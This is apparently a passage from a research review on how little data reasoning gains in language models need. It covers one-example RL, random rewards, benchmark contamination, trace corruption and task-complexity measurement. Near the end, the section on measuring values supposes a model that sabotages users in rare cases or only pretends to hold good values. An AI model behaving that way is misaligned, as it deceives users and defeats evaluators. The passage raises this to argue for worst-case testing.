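Reinforcement learning has produced large gains from far fewer than 800 examples. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, cut the training set for this method to a single problem.

"Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example" mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model that Alibaba built for mathematics. To choose a single training problem, the researchers first trained the model on 1,209 problems and ranked these by how much the model's success rate on each varied during training. Then they went back to the original base model, copied one problem 128 times to fill a batch, and had the model attempt every copy eight times before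 each round of updates.

The top-ranked problem, which isn't very hard, asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Before training on it, the model usually got everything right up to the final cube root, and 58% of its sampled answers were 12.7, which is accurate. The dataset's reference answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong. The table gives the model's MATH500 scores, in percent, before and after training on this one problem, and after training on the whole set.

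| Topic | Before training | After the sail problem | After all 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 37.1 | 88.7 | 91.9 |
| Counting and probability | 31.6 | 63.2 | 68.4 |
| Geometry | 39.0 | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| Intermediate algebra | 43.3 | 62.9 | 57.7 |
| Number theory | 24.2 | 79.0 | 85.5 |
| Prealgebra | 36.6 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| Precalculus | 33.9 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| All topics | 36.0 | 74.0 | 75.2 |

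The team reports each trained model's best MATH500 score from any point in training. This slightly inflates the trained models' scores, but not enough to explain a 38-point gain. Most of the other problems they tried as the single example added roughly 30 points or more. Even a problem with a wrong reference answer added 18, though the model almost never matched that answer and so was almost never rewarded.

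Training on one problem did not create the skills it improved. One algebra problem can't teach number theory, yet training on it more than tripled the number theory score. The gain also depended on the starting model, since the same problem raised the score of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to only 45.8%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

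The improvement is less impressive than the table suggests, though. When asked to find the roots of an equation, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave a final answer, which loses marks whatever the model knows. Wang and colleagues found that the gain from training on some of the problems may come mainly from fixing this fault. They found that a large part of the gain from the full set of 1,209 also comes from fixing it, though the sail problem clearly added something more. When they trained the model only to vary its outputs, with no reward, its MATH500 score rose by 27.4 points. Some of the gain therefore came from a skill that the model was close to using by default.

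### Rewards that contain no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how little information a reward can contain and still help. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model in the same series, and changed only the reward rule between runs. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH500 score by 29.1 points, from a starting score of 49.4%. Rewarding answers that matched a chosen wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding at random, with a 50% chance for each answer, raised it by 21.4.

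Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so these gains must draw on something the model already had. Shao and colleagues point in particular to Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. After training with uninformative rewards, the share with code rose to around 90% or more.

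A revision from February 2026 offers a mechanism. The training algorithm limits how much one update can change an output's probability, and this limit can bias the updates towards what the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are unrelated to quality.

The coding habit can't explain the whole gain. If answers with and without code had each kept their accuracy, a shift from 65% to 90% code would have raised the score to only about 58%, not the 71% the model reached with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, suggests that the starting score depended partly on the prompt's wording. An irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model's MATH500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt.

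The effect also depends heavily on the starting model. Llama models and OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly improved little or got worse with uninformative rewards, and the two OLMo models improved significantly only when the rewards tracked correct answers. The first version of the paper interpreted these results as a sign that reinforcement learning triggers latent reasoning abilities. The revised abstract more cautiously warns that large gains on Qwen models can arise from random rewards without reflecting "genuine capability improvements".

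### Whether the models had memorised the tests

Another explanation is that Qwen saw the test problems in pretraining, and that almost any further training helps it recall them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) makes this case. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems in MATH500 when given 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. That rate is too high for guessing, so the Qwen model had almost certainly seen many of the problems before. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

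AIME shows a similar split between old and new tests. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards added 15.3 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 and random rewards added 10.2. On AIME 2025, which contains questions written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards kept a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between -0.4 and 4.5 points. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 1,209 problems, which added 13.7 points on AIME 2024 but only 7.9 on AIME 2025, raising the 2025 score from about two problems to about four. Training on the sail problem alone added 4.1 points on the 2025 exam, or just over one problem. So the gains from informative training shrink but persist on newer tests, while most of the gain from random rewards disappears.

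Researchers still disagree about how much memorisation explains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internals of the Qwen2.5 models and describes a switch from reasoning to recall during training with uninformative rewards. But it treats every question that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked into the model's training data. A model that had learned to reason better would show the same pattern, so the paper assumes part of its conclusion.

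*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), by contrast, argues that its own training problems don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because the test problems could still have been in the pretraining text. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a third group of researchers credits the model's general strength and points to gains from uninformative rewards outside the Qwen family. The review treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts and training settings.

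For s1 and LIMO, the doubt is greatest for MATH500, where both teams had their statistically firmest results. The reconstruction figure comes from Qwen2.5-Math, whereas both teams trained a general-purpose model from the same family, which may have shared much of its pretraining text. AIME 2024 is also doubtful because of its date. Newer tests are more reassuring, since LIMO's score on AIME 2025 is very unlikely to have come from recall. On the 2024 Chinese high-school league, fine-tuning on LIMO's original 817 examples raised the score from 27.3% to 75.4%, and Ye and colleagues state that this training set contained no Chinese problems.

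### A harder case: the same traces in two generations of Qwen

Reasoning traces are harder to classify than the sail problem. At thousands of words each, 817 of them amount to perhaps a few million words of worked competition mathematics, which is enough to teach something. The best evidence that they mostly brought out a latent skill comes from Ye and colleagues, who used the traces to train both Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model behind LIMO, and Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, from the previous generation. The two models have the same architecture and 32 billion parameters each.

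After identical fine-tuning, the newer model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and the older one 10.0%, or about 17 problems versus three. On MATH500 they scored 94.8% and 60.4%. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to Alibaba's improvements to the newer model's pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code.

The comparison shows that the traces aren't enough on their own to produce the skill. Both models were fine-tuned on the same traces and had the same number of parameters, but the older one still failed nearly all of the AIME problems. The gap between the two scores overstates what the traces did for the newer model, because that model already scored 16.5% before fine-tuning, more than the older one scored afterwards. The comparison also doesn't show how much the older model gained, because it includes only scores after fine-tuning.

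The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Alibaba had already instruction-tuned both models before Ye and colleagues fine-tuned them, and the newer one may have trained on far more worked mathematics at that stage. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune the two base models, taken straight from pretraining, on the same traces.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide some of the missing evidence in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned eight models, including the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek's R1. Seven of the eight improved noticeably, so the benefit doesn't seem to require Alibaba's later training, although 17,000 traces is about 20 times as many as LIMO used.

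Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with giving the untuned models more attempts. They sampled up to 128 answers to each olympiad-level problem in OlympiadBench and used a checker with access to the solution to pick the best one. A fine-tuned model with one attempt did about as well as the untuned model with 2 to 16. Models that gained little from extra attempts also gained little from fine-tuning on the traces. Llama-3.1-8B stayed below 10% with eight attempts, and fine-tuning barely improved it.

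This is strong evidence that the skill was latent before fine-tuning. A model that can solve a problem once in every few attempts already knows the mathematics required, and the traces made it succeed more reliably. The evidence would be weaker on a multiple-choice test, where repeated guessing alone produces correct answers.

### Which parts of a trace matter

If the traces taught mathematics, errors in them should seriously hurt the model's performance. Li and colleagues tested this with 4,618 correct traces written by QwQ-32B-Preview for mathematics problems. They altered the traces, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each altered version, and tested the resulting models on four sets of competition problems.

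Some changes affected the content of individual steps. The researchers replaced the correct traces with ones that reached wrong answers, changed digits at random, or removed reasoning keywords such as "wait". Other changes broke the connections between steps. For these, another language model divided each trace into steps, and the researchers shuffled some steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems. They did not change the final write-up of each solution. The scores are in percent.

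| Training traces | Average of four tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 36.7 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 | 33.3 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 26.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
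| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | 26.7 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 13.3 |
| 67% of steps from other problems | 52.0 | 20.0 |
| All steps from other problems | 44.5 | 10.0 |

The AIME column covers only 30 problems, so the average is more reliable. Training on unaltered traces added 9.6 points. Training on traces that all reached wrong answers produced about two thirds of that gain, which is consistent with s1's success with a training set in which nearly half the traces were wrong. Traces with 70% of their digits randomized still produced more than half of the gain. Shuffling two thirds of the steps removed nearly all of it, and deleting or replacing that many made the model worse than it was before training.

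When every digit in the training examples was random, the model's performance collapsed, presumably because it had learned to write random digits. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that structure matters and content doesn't, is therefore too strong. The abstract of the version published in November 2025 is more careful about structure, claiming only that breaking it leads to smaller improvements or even worse performance.

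The damaged models also show that writing a lot and sounding careful isn't enough. After training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, the model used 45 times as many reasoning keywords and wrote nine times as much as before, but its accuracy fell. After training on shuffled traces, it opened more than 92% of its answers with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

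This helps to explain why LIMO's crude scoring formula worked. The formula rewarded words such as "perhaps" and "verify", although Li and colleagues found that a model could do without nearly all such words. In LIMO's pool of solutions, the words probably marked traces in which later steps actually checked and corrected earlier ones.

A further result counts against the idea that the traces supplied knowledge. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, worked about as well as full fine-tuning while updating fewer than 5% of the parameters. Earlier studies had found LoRA much weaker than full fine-tuning when a task depends on new knowledge.

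In the other, they fine-tuned the same model on the short worked solutions from NuminaMath. The model's MATH500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. On AIME, its average answer went from 825 tokens to 687, and it solved four of the 30 problems, down from five. The model trained on long traces wrote an average of 15,902 tokens and solved 12. If the model had mainly lacked mathematical content, the short solutions should have helped at least somewhat.

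### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

One study of the models' internals complicates this picture. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) examined whether training gives a model new reasoning operations, such as checking a result or backtracking, or only makes it better at choosing when to use the ones it has. They call the trained models "thinking models".

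They collected the activations of each thinking model, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and sorted its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they looked for a direction in which pushing the base model's activations would induce that step. Then they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the thinking model's activations determined which kind of step to induce. If the hybrid performed nearly as well as the thinking model, the base model must already have been able to perform those steps.

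The results depended on how the thinking model had been trained. On three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap between base and thinking model when the thinking model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% when it was fine-tuned on another model's traces. The clearest comparison starts from Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 61% on MATH500. The hybrid built from a reinforcement-learning model reached 81.8%, while the thinking model itself scored 95.8%. The hybrid built from a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces reached only 66.4%, although that thinking model scored 97.5%. The choice of step also mattered. When the researchers induced a random kind of step instead of the chosen one, recovery with two of the reinforcement-learning models fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

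Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces adds new ones. Because s1 and LIMO both used supervised fine-tuning on the traces of stronger models, this finding is the strongest evidence against the view that their gains came from skills the models already had.

This evidence isn't decisive, however. Venhoff and colleagues say the low recovery could mean that their method failed to find the right directions. DeepSeek's fine-tuned models also had far larger training sets than s1 or LIMO, so they had more opportunity to learn new operations. And recovery rose with model size, from essentially nothing for the two smallest fine-tuned models to between 15% and 20% for the two largest. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models already have more of the skills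 the teacher demonstrates.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion for reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning, using 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The training raised average accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model generate answers, but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

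Changing 4% of the tokens has a large effect because the base model continues from each substituted word. Its answers grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. But simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit, which is another reason for caution about s1's budget forcing. The useful substitutions depended on the point the answer had reached, and the trained model had learned to make them.

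### New mathematics or a new way of working

Most of this evidence suggests that the small datasets taught very little mathematics. Traces with wrong answers and corrupted digits still helped, the gains reached subjects the training never covered, and untuned models could often solve the same problems given several attempts. Fine-tuning mostly changed how the model worked. On AIME problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct used essentially no reasoning keywords before fine-tuning and an average of 261 per answer afterwards. It also learned to connect the steps, which the keywords alone could not do.

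It is less certain whether the habit of working at length was latent. Wang and colleagues found some self-checking in their base model, and Zhang and colleagues found that theirs wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per answer, compared with 5.7 after reinforcement learning. So at least these base models had the components of the habit but rarely used them. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces may also have added or reshaped some components, as Venhoff and colleagues believe. The mathematical ability in s1 and LIMO was probably latent, while the habit of working at length was partly latent and possibly partly new.

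In the thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) describes learning new knowledge from small, specialized collections of text after pretraining as "highly data-inefficient". He proposes to get around this by rewriting such a collection into a much larger and more varied synthetic one. If he is right, 800 examples can teach a model to use mathematics it has already learned, but a subject missing from its pretraining would take far more text.

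## What the count of a thousand examples leaves out

If the traces in s1 and LIMO mostly taught a model to use mathematics it already had, then 800 or 1,000 examples were only the last step of a long process. LIMA's 1,000 examples were a last step too. Comparing the experiments by their number of examples leaves out the earlier steps, which took different amounts of training.

### Inputs outside the count

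| Input | LIMA | s1 | LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaMA 65B, a base model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Pretraining text | 1.4 trillion tokens | 18 trillion tokens | 18 trillion tokens |
| Earlier instruction tuning | None | Over a million examples, then reinforcement learning | Same as s1 |
| Source of the answers | Website contributors and the research team | Gemini Flash Thinking | Three strong reasoning models |
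| Pool to choose from | Public websites | 59,029 questions, each with a trace | Tens of millions of problems |

Alibaba increased its pretraining data from 7 trillion tokens for Qwen2 to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models. That is about 13 times as much text as Meta used for LLaMA. The s1 training set contains 4.7 million tokens, so Qwen2.5 had already trained on nearly four million tokens for every token in s1. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that the pretraining data also included mathematical text from Alibaba's specialist mathematics models and code from its programming models. Ye and colleagues describe similar growth at Meta, where Llama 2 trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total and Llama 3 on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone. They give this growth as one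 reason LIMO came two years after LIMA.

A second difference between the starting models matters more for the comparison. Nobody had trained LLaMA 65B to act as an assistant before Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it, so all of its assistant training came from their 1,000 examples. The s1 and LIMO teams began with an instruction-tuned model. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Alibaba fine-tuned that model on more than a million examples, in two passes. The mathematical examples were step-by-step solutions to problems from public datasets, school collections and synthetic sources. Several stages of reinforcement learning followed the fine-tuning.

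The two sets of a thousand examples are therefore not directly comparable. LIMA's examples taught a model trained only to predict text to hold a conversation, while s1's were added to a million earlier examples, many of which already showed a model how to work through a problem. A defender of the asymmetry claim could fairly say that the reasoning experiments had a head start. The base models that Li and colleagues improved with reasoning traces had no such head start, but they were smaller and got 17,000 traces. Neither s1 nor LIMO tested its examples on the base version of Qwen2.5-32B.

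A third input is the teacher that wrote the answers. Seven days after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues released a second version, s1.1. They kept the same 1,000 questions but had DeepSeek's R1 write the traces instead of Gemini. These are the scores of both models without budget forcing, with the number of correct answers in brackets for the two 30-problem exams:

| Test | Gemini's traces | R1's traces |
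|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% (15) | 56.7% (17) |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% (8) | 50.0% (15) |
| MATH500 | 92.6% | 94.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.6% | 60.6% |

The number of examples stayed at 1,000, but the score on the newer exam nearly doubled. A seven-problem gain on one exam could partly be luck, but scores rose on all four tests. R1's traces also reached a correct answer more often than Gemini's (63.0% against 53.6%). The team tried traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 as well and found them less useful than R1's. The effect of a thousand examples therefore depends on who or what writes them, and the count leaves out R1's own training. LIMA's count likewise leaves out the work of the people who wrote and voted on Stack Exchange answers.

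Selection also uses far more data than the final set contains. Gemini wrote a trace for every question in the s1 pool, averaging about 3,600 tokens, for a total of over 200 million tokens. The team kept about 2% of them. LIMO's filters, with up to 32 attempts at each problem, also used data that the final count leaves out.

Finally, examples differ in length. An average LIMA example has about 750 tokens and an average s1 example about 4,700, so the s1 model learned from about six times as much text. Muennighoff and colleagues showed how much length can matter by training the model twice on the same 1,000 examples, first with every example cut off after 4,096 tokens, which shortened 74% of them, and then with the full examples. The first version solved 9 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, only one more than the model had solved before any fine-tuning, and the second solved 15.

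The extra text was probably only part of the reason. Cutting an example off usually removes its final answer, so the model trained on truncated examples got less practice at stopping and answering. It wrote an average of 20,721 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem, three times as many as the model trained on full examples. The two models scored within a point of each other on MATH500 and GPQA, but a dataset can still keep its 1,000 examples and lose most of its effect on a hard test.

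### Task complexity

A better unit would cover long and short examples, and methods that use no examples, such as a well-written prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring all of them in bits.

They define a task T by its possible inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule that scores each answer. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ. If the program can use a model with parameters θ, the definition becomes:

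C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

This measure counts the length of the program P but not the model. To score 90% on grade-school word problems without a model, the program would have to handle English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. With a good model, it might need only a few instructions. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that for many useful tasks the shortest program is long without a pretrained model and short with one.

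The authors chose not to count the length of the model, but they also prove a bound that includes it. A task's complexity without the model is at most its complexity with the model, plus the length of the shortest description of the model, plus a small constant. The proof is simple because a program can always include the whole model. A short program that uses the model may therefore depend on gigabytes of parameters that someone else paid to produce.

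Each of the usual ways to adapt a model becomes a program in this scheme:

- **Training data.** The program contains compressed examples and a short script that fine-tunes the model on them. The model helps with the compression, since text that it predicts well takes few bits to store.
- **Parameter changes.** The program contains a small set of added parameters, as in LoRA, and a script that attaches them to the model.
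- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt, usually with a few worked examples, and the script puts it in front of each question.

Measuring weight changes and datasets in the same unit can change which one seems small. Earlier researchers compressed the difference between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per parameter, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, that is still 3 billion bits. The largest fine-tuning dataset in the study takes up about 30 million bits, so storing the data and repeating the training would take about a hundredth of the storage.

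No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so researchers can only build programs that work and measure their length. Each length is an upper bound on the task's true complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the script, the stored data and any stored parameters in that length, but not standard Python libraries.

### How many bits three tasks take

The study covers SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Their developers published the training data, so the researchers could choose checkpoints from before and after each stage. They tested grade-school mathematics with GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and instruction following with IFEval. IFEval adds rules to a request, such as using only lowercase letters, and automatically checks whether the response follows them. The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap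 with a reference translation on a 100-point scale. The table shows what programs of different lengths achieved with pretrained models.

| Task | Model | Score reached | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Olmo3 32B | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Mathematics | Olmo3 32B | 78.4% | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Mathematics | Olmo3 7B | 67.6%, its best | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) |
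| Mathematics | SmolLM3 3B | 58.4%, its best | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) |
| Translation | Olmo3 7B | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |
| Instruction following | Olmo3 7B | 68.5%, its best | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) |

Before any adaptation, none of the three models scored above 29.6% in mathematics. A program of 545 bytes, about the length of a few sentences, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Most of those bytes probably aren't mathematics. The shortest programs in the study were mainly prompts, and the script that applies a prompt takes 463 bytes by itself, which would leave about 80 bytes for the prompt.

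Raising the score by another 6.2 points took a program about 275 times as long, and even the largest programs did not improve on that by much. So saying that a short program is enough for a skill means little without giving the score it reaches. Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis had shown that on many tasks a model keeps improving as it gets more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this result to reply that a short program can be enough for a good score even if the best possible score takes a far longer one.

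The comparison between mathematics and instruction following fits the asymmetry claim less well. Following rules about format is closer to assistant manner than arithmetic is, yet with Olmo3 7B, the best instruction-following score took a program five times as long as the best mathematics score. If manner always took a shorter program than skill, the instruction-following program should have been the shorter one.

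The opposite is true for SmolLM3, whose best instruction-following score took just over 10 million bits, against 50 billion for mathematics. But 50 billion bits is roughly what it takes to store every parameter of the fine-tuned model. A program that stored the training data instead and repeated the fine-tuning should get a similar result with about 30 million bits, so the reported figure is a very loose upper limit. This evidence is a poor basis for ranking the two tasks, especially since 68% on word problems isn't obviously equivalent to 68% on formatting rules.

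### What pretraining and later training each contribute

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared checkpoints of the same model with random parameters, after pretraining, and after all later training, including instruction tuning. With random parameters, Olmo3 7B's best scores were 1.1% in mathematics and 26.6% in instruction following, where even gibberish can presumably satisfy some instructions, such as a ban on commas. After pretraining, its best scores were the 67.6% and 68.5% in the table. Pretraining made good scores possible, but only with long programs. At 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, every pretrained model still scored far below its best.

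The later training raised scores further, taking SmolLM3 from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction following. After this training, lengthening a program beyond about 10,000 bits barely helped, and the authors conclude that a program of less than a kilobyte is now enough for high performance.

Part of this drop occurred because the models had already practised these tasks. The paper notes that the developers had included training data for both benchmarks in the later training. To separate this effect from a more general one, the paper also tests the models on translation and a language-inference task.

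The pattern matters for s1 and LIMO because both teams started from a model that had already been through this kind of later training. SmolLM3's developers used 37.5 billion tokens of text for that training, or about 150 gigabytes. Measuring only what comes after it gives a program of a kilobyte and counts none of that text. LIMA's model had no later training beyond its 1,000 examples. In the definition, θ is therefore a base model for LIMA and an instruction-tuned model for s1 and LIMO.

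### A short program can be expensive to find

The s1 dataset shows how a dataset's length can differ from the number of bits needed to specify it. Suppose two people both have the pool of 59,029 questions and traces, and one wants to tell the other which 1,000 to train on. Naming one item from the pool takes just under 16 bits, so naming 1,000 in order takes about 15,850. The order doesn't matter, which saves about 8,530 bits and leaves roughly 7,300 bits, or 913 bytes.

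The size of the pool hardly affects the number of bits. Picking 800 problems from 10 million, a pool on LIMO's scale, takes about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. The outcome of all the filtering both teams did, with its thousands of hours of model output, can be recorded in less than a page of text.

But the message is useless without the pool, and the pool's traces came from a strong reasoning model that Google had to train first. Under the definition of task complexity, the program can't refer to an outside pool, so it would have to contain the 1,000 traces themselves. If the starting model could compress them to one bit per token, which is a guess for illustration, the program would take up nearly 600 kilobytes. That figure leaves out the teacher and the 58,029 traces that the team wrote and set aside.

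Vergara-Browne and colleagues state that they measure only the final program, not the procedure that produces it. Their instruction-following figures show what this omits. The training data came from the thinking version of Olmo3 32B, which its developers had trained by reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The model wrote ten answers to each of 15,000 requests, and the researchers kept the correct ones and removed duplicates, which left 37,000 examples.

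Counting examples is a sensible way to find out how much information a model lacks. But "cheap" can also mean that supplying the information takes little work, and even a small amount of information can be hard to find. A safe's combination has only a few digits, but guessing it can take a long time. Similarly, a short program that gives a model good values might exist without anyone knowing how to find it.

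### What a measurement for values would need

None of the study's tasks tests values. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that models are "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned" to it, to avoid confusion with the AI safety literature. Their instruction-following test checks for commas and capital letters, which a model could get right whatever its aims.

In principle, the framework could cover values. The inputs would have to be situations in which aims conflict, such as a user asking for something that would harm a third person, and many would need to differ from anything in the training examples. Drawing training and test items from the same source, as is usual, would not test whether the model's dispositions hold in other situations.

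A scoring rule for values would be harder to write than one for instruction following. For instruction following, the researchers chose rules that software can check, because human judges are expensive and model judges are less reliable. No comparable check exists for honesty or concern for others, and a judge who reads only the answer may reward a model for sounding principled.

Another problem is that task complexity uses the mean score over all inputs, so a model that behaves well in 999 cases out of 1,000 and sabotages its user in the other one would score 99.9%. A measure for values would have to score the worst case or give rare disasters much more weight. The test would also need to include conditions in which a model that was only pretending to have good values would behave badly.

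The type of program matters as well. The shortest program that scores well might be a prompt telling the model to be honest, and the honesty could disappear once someone else wrote the prompt. Values are stable dispositions, so a fair test would keep the program fixed while other people try to talk the model out of its values.

Even with such a test, comparing values with capabilities would require the same starting model for both, preferably a base model, and results over a range of scores. Researchers would also need to search about as hard for short programs on each side. If they found a 10-kilobyte program for honesty and a megabyte one for algebra, that wouldn't show that honesty is simpler, because someone might later find a shorter one for algebra.

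## How far small reasoning datasets go

According to the parity objection, a model can gain some capabilities from as little data as LIMA used. Whether that is true depends on what score counts as having the capability, because the first part of a skill may take far less data than the rest. The s1 team's results suggest this. Muennighoff and colleagues compared their model with one that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, using 800,000 of R1's reasoning traces. DeepSeek's model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, about five problems more than s1's 56.7% with budget forcing. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could close the gap.

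The extra data mattered much less on the other tests, where DeepSeek's model led by 1.3 points on MATH500 and 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond. But comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of quantity. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B, two other open models in the same table, each had 17,000 training examples, yet they scored 43.3% and 63.3% on AIME 2024. A cleaner test would change only the number of examples and keep the starting model and the kind of trace the same. The s1 team's comparison of 1,000 examples with 59,000 came close, but the larger set also contained easier and messier questions.

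### From 100 examples to 20,000

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the cleaner test in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model for both s1 and LIMO, on R1's traces for public mathematics problems. They excluded traces with wrong answers and sampled the rest at random from a range of topics. Each fine-tuned model's score is its average over eight attempts at every AIME 2024 problem.

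They also sorted the 30 problems by difficulty, using the results of several existing models. Four were easy, meaning the starting model solved them more than half the time. Ten were medium, which models fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples usually solved. Four were extremely hard, and almost every model failed them. The remaining 12 were hard. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were correct.

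| Training examples | Easy | Medium | Hard | All 30 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 31.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 59.6 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 63.8 |

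The first 1,000 examples raised the overall score by 41 points, or about 12 problems. The next 9,000 added 11 points, or about three problems, and doubling the set to 20,000 lowered the score by one problem. Most of the early gain came from the medium problems. Once the model could solve nearly all of those, further improvement had to come from the hard problems and was slower.

The sorting makes this pattern look neater than it is. Sun and colleagues defined medium problems as the ones that small-data models usually solve, so another small-data model was likely to do well on them. But the last column doesn't depend on the sorting, and it also rises steeply and then slowly.

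The smallest number of examples that works depends on the training settings. With 100 examples the model got worse, perhaps because five passes in batches of 32 give at most 20 parameter updates. Ye and colleagues made 15 passes in the LIMO experiments and reached 57.5% with 400 selected examples. So 1,000 is not a fixed minimum, and a developer who trains for longer may need fewer.

Sun and colleagues also tested the published s1 and LIMO models, which makes their study a partial replication. s1 averaged 35.8%, far below the 50.0% its developers reported without budget forcing, and LIMO averaged 53.8%. Hariri and colleagues would expect such differences, since the two teams generated their answers differently. The gains over the starting model matched the original results much more closely than the scores did. Sun and colleagues scored the starting model at only 14.6%, so s1 gained 21 points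 in their test, compared with 23 in its developers' test. LIMO gained 39 points, compared with 41 for the original version in Ye and colleagues' tests.

Selecting problems carefully made little difference. The model trained on the 1,000 randomly chosen R1 traces scored 55.7%, about the same as LIMO and s1.1, the version of s1 that also learned from R1. Training on 1,000 traces from any single branch of mathematics gave between 51.0% and 58.6%. The team also built a set of about 1,000 problems that resembled the hard test questions, which gave it an unfair advantage. That set raised the score on those questions by about five points over a random set, while doubling the random set added at least seven. The kind of trace mattered more. Gemini's traces and the shortest R1 traces did not bring the model to 90% on the medium problems, but 500 or more long R1 traces on any topic roughly did.

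This supports the parity objection in one respect, because the part of the gain that needs few examples doesn't require LIMO's elaborate filters. But the random examples came from a collection of competition-style problems with verified answers, so they were far from arbitrary text.

### Why the harder problems take more data

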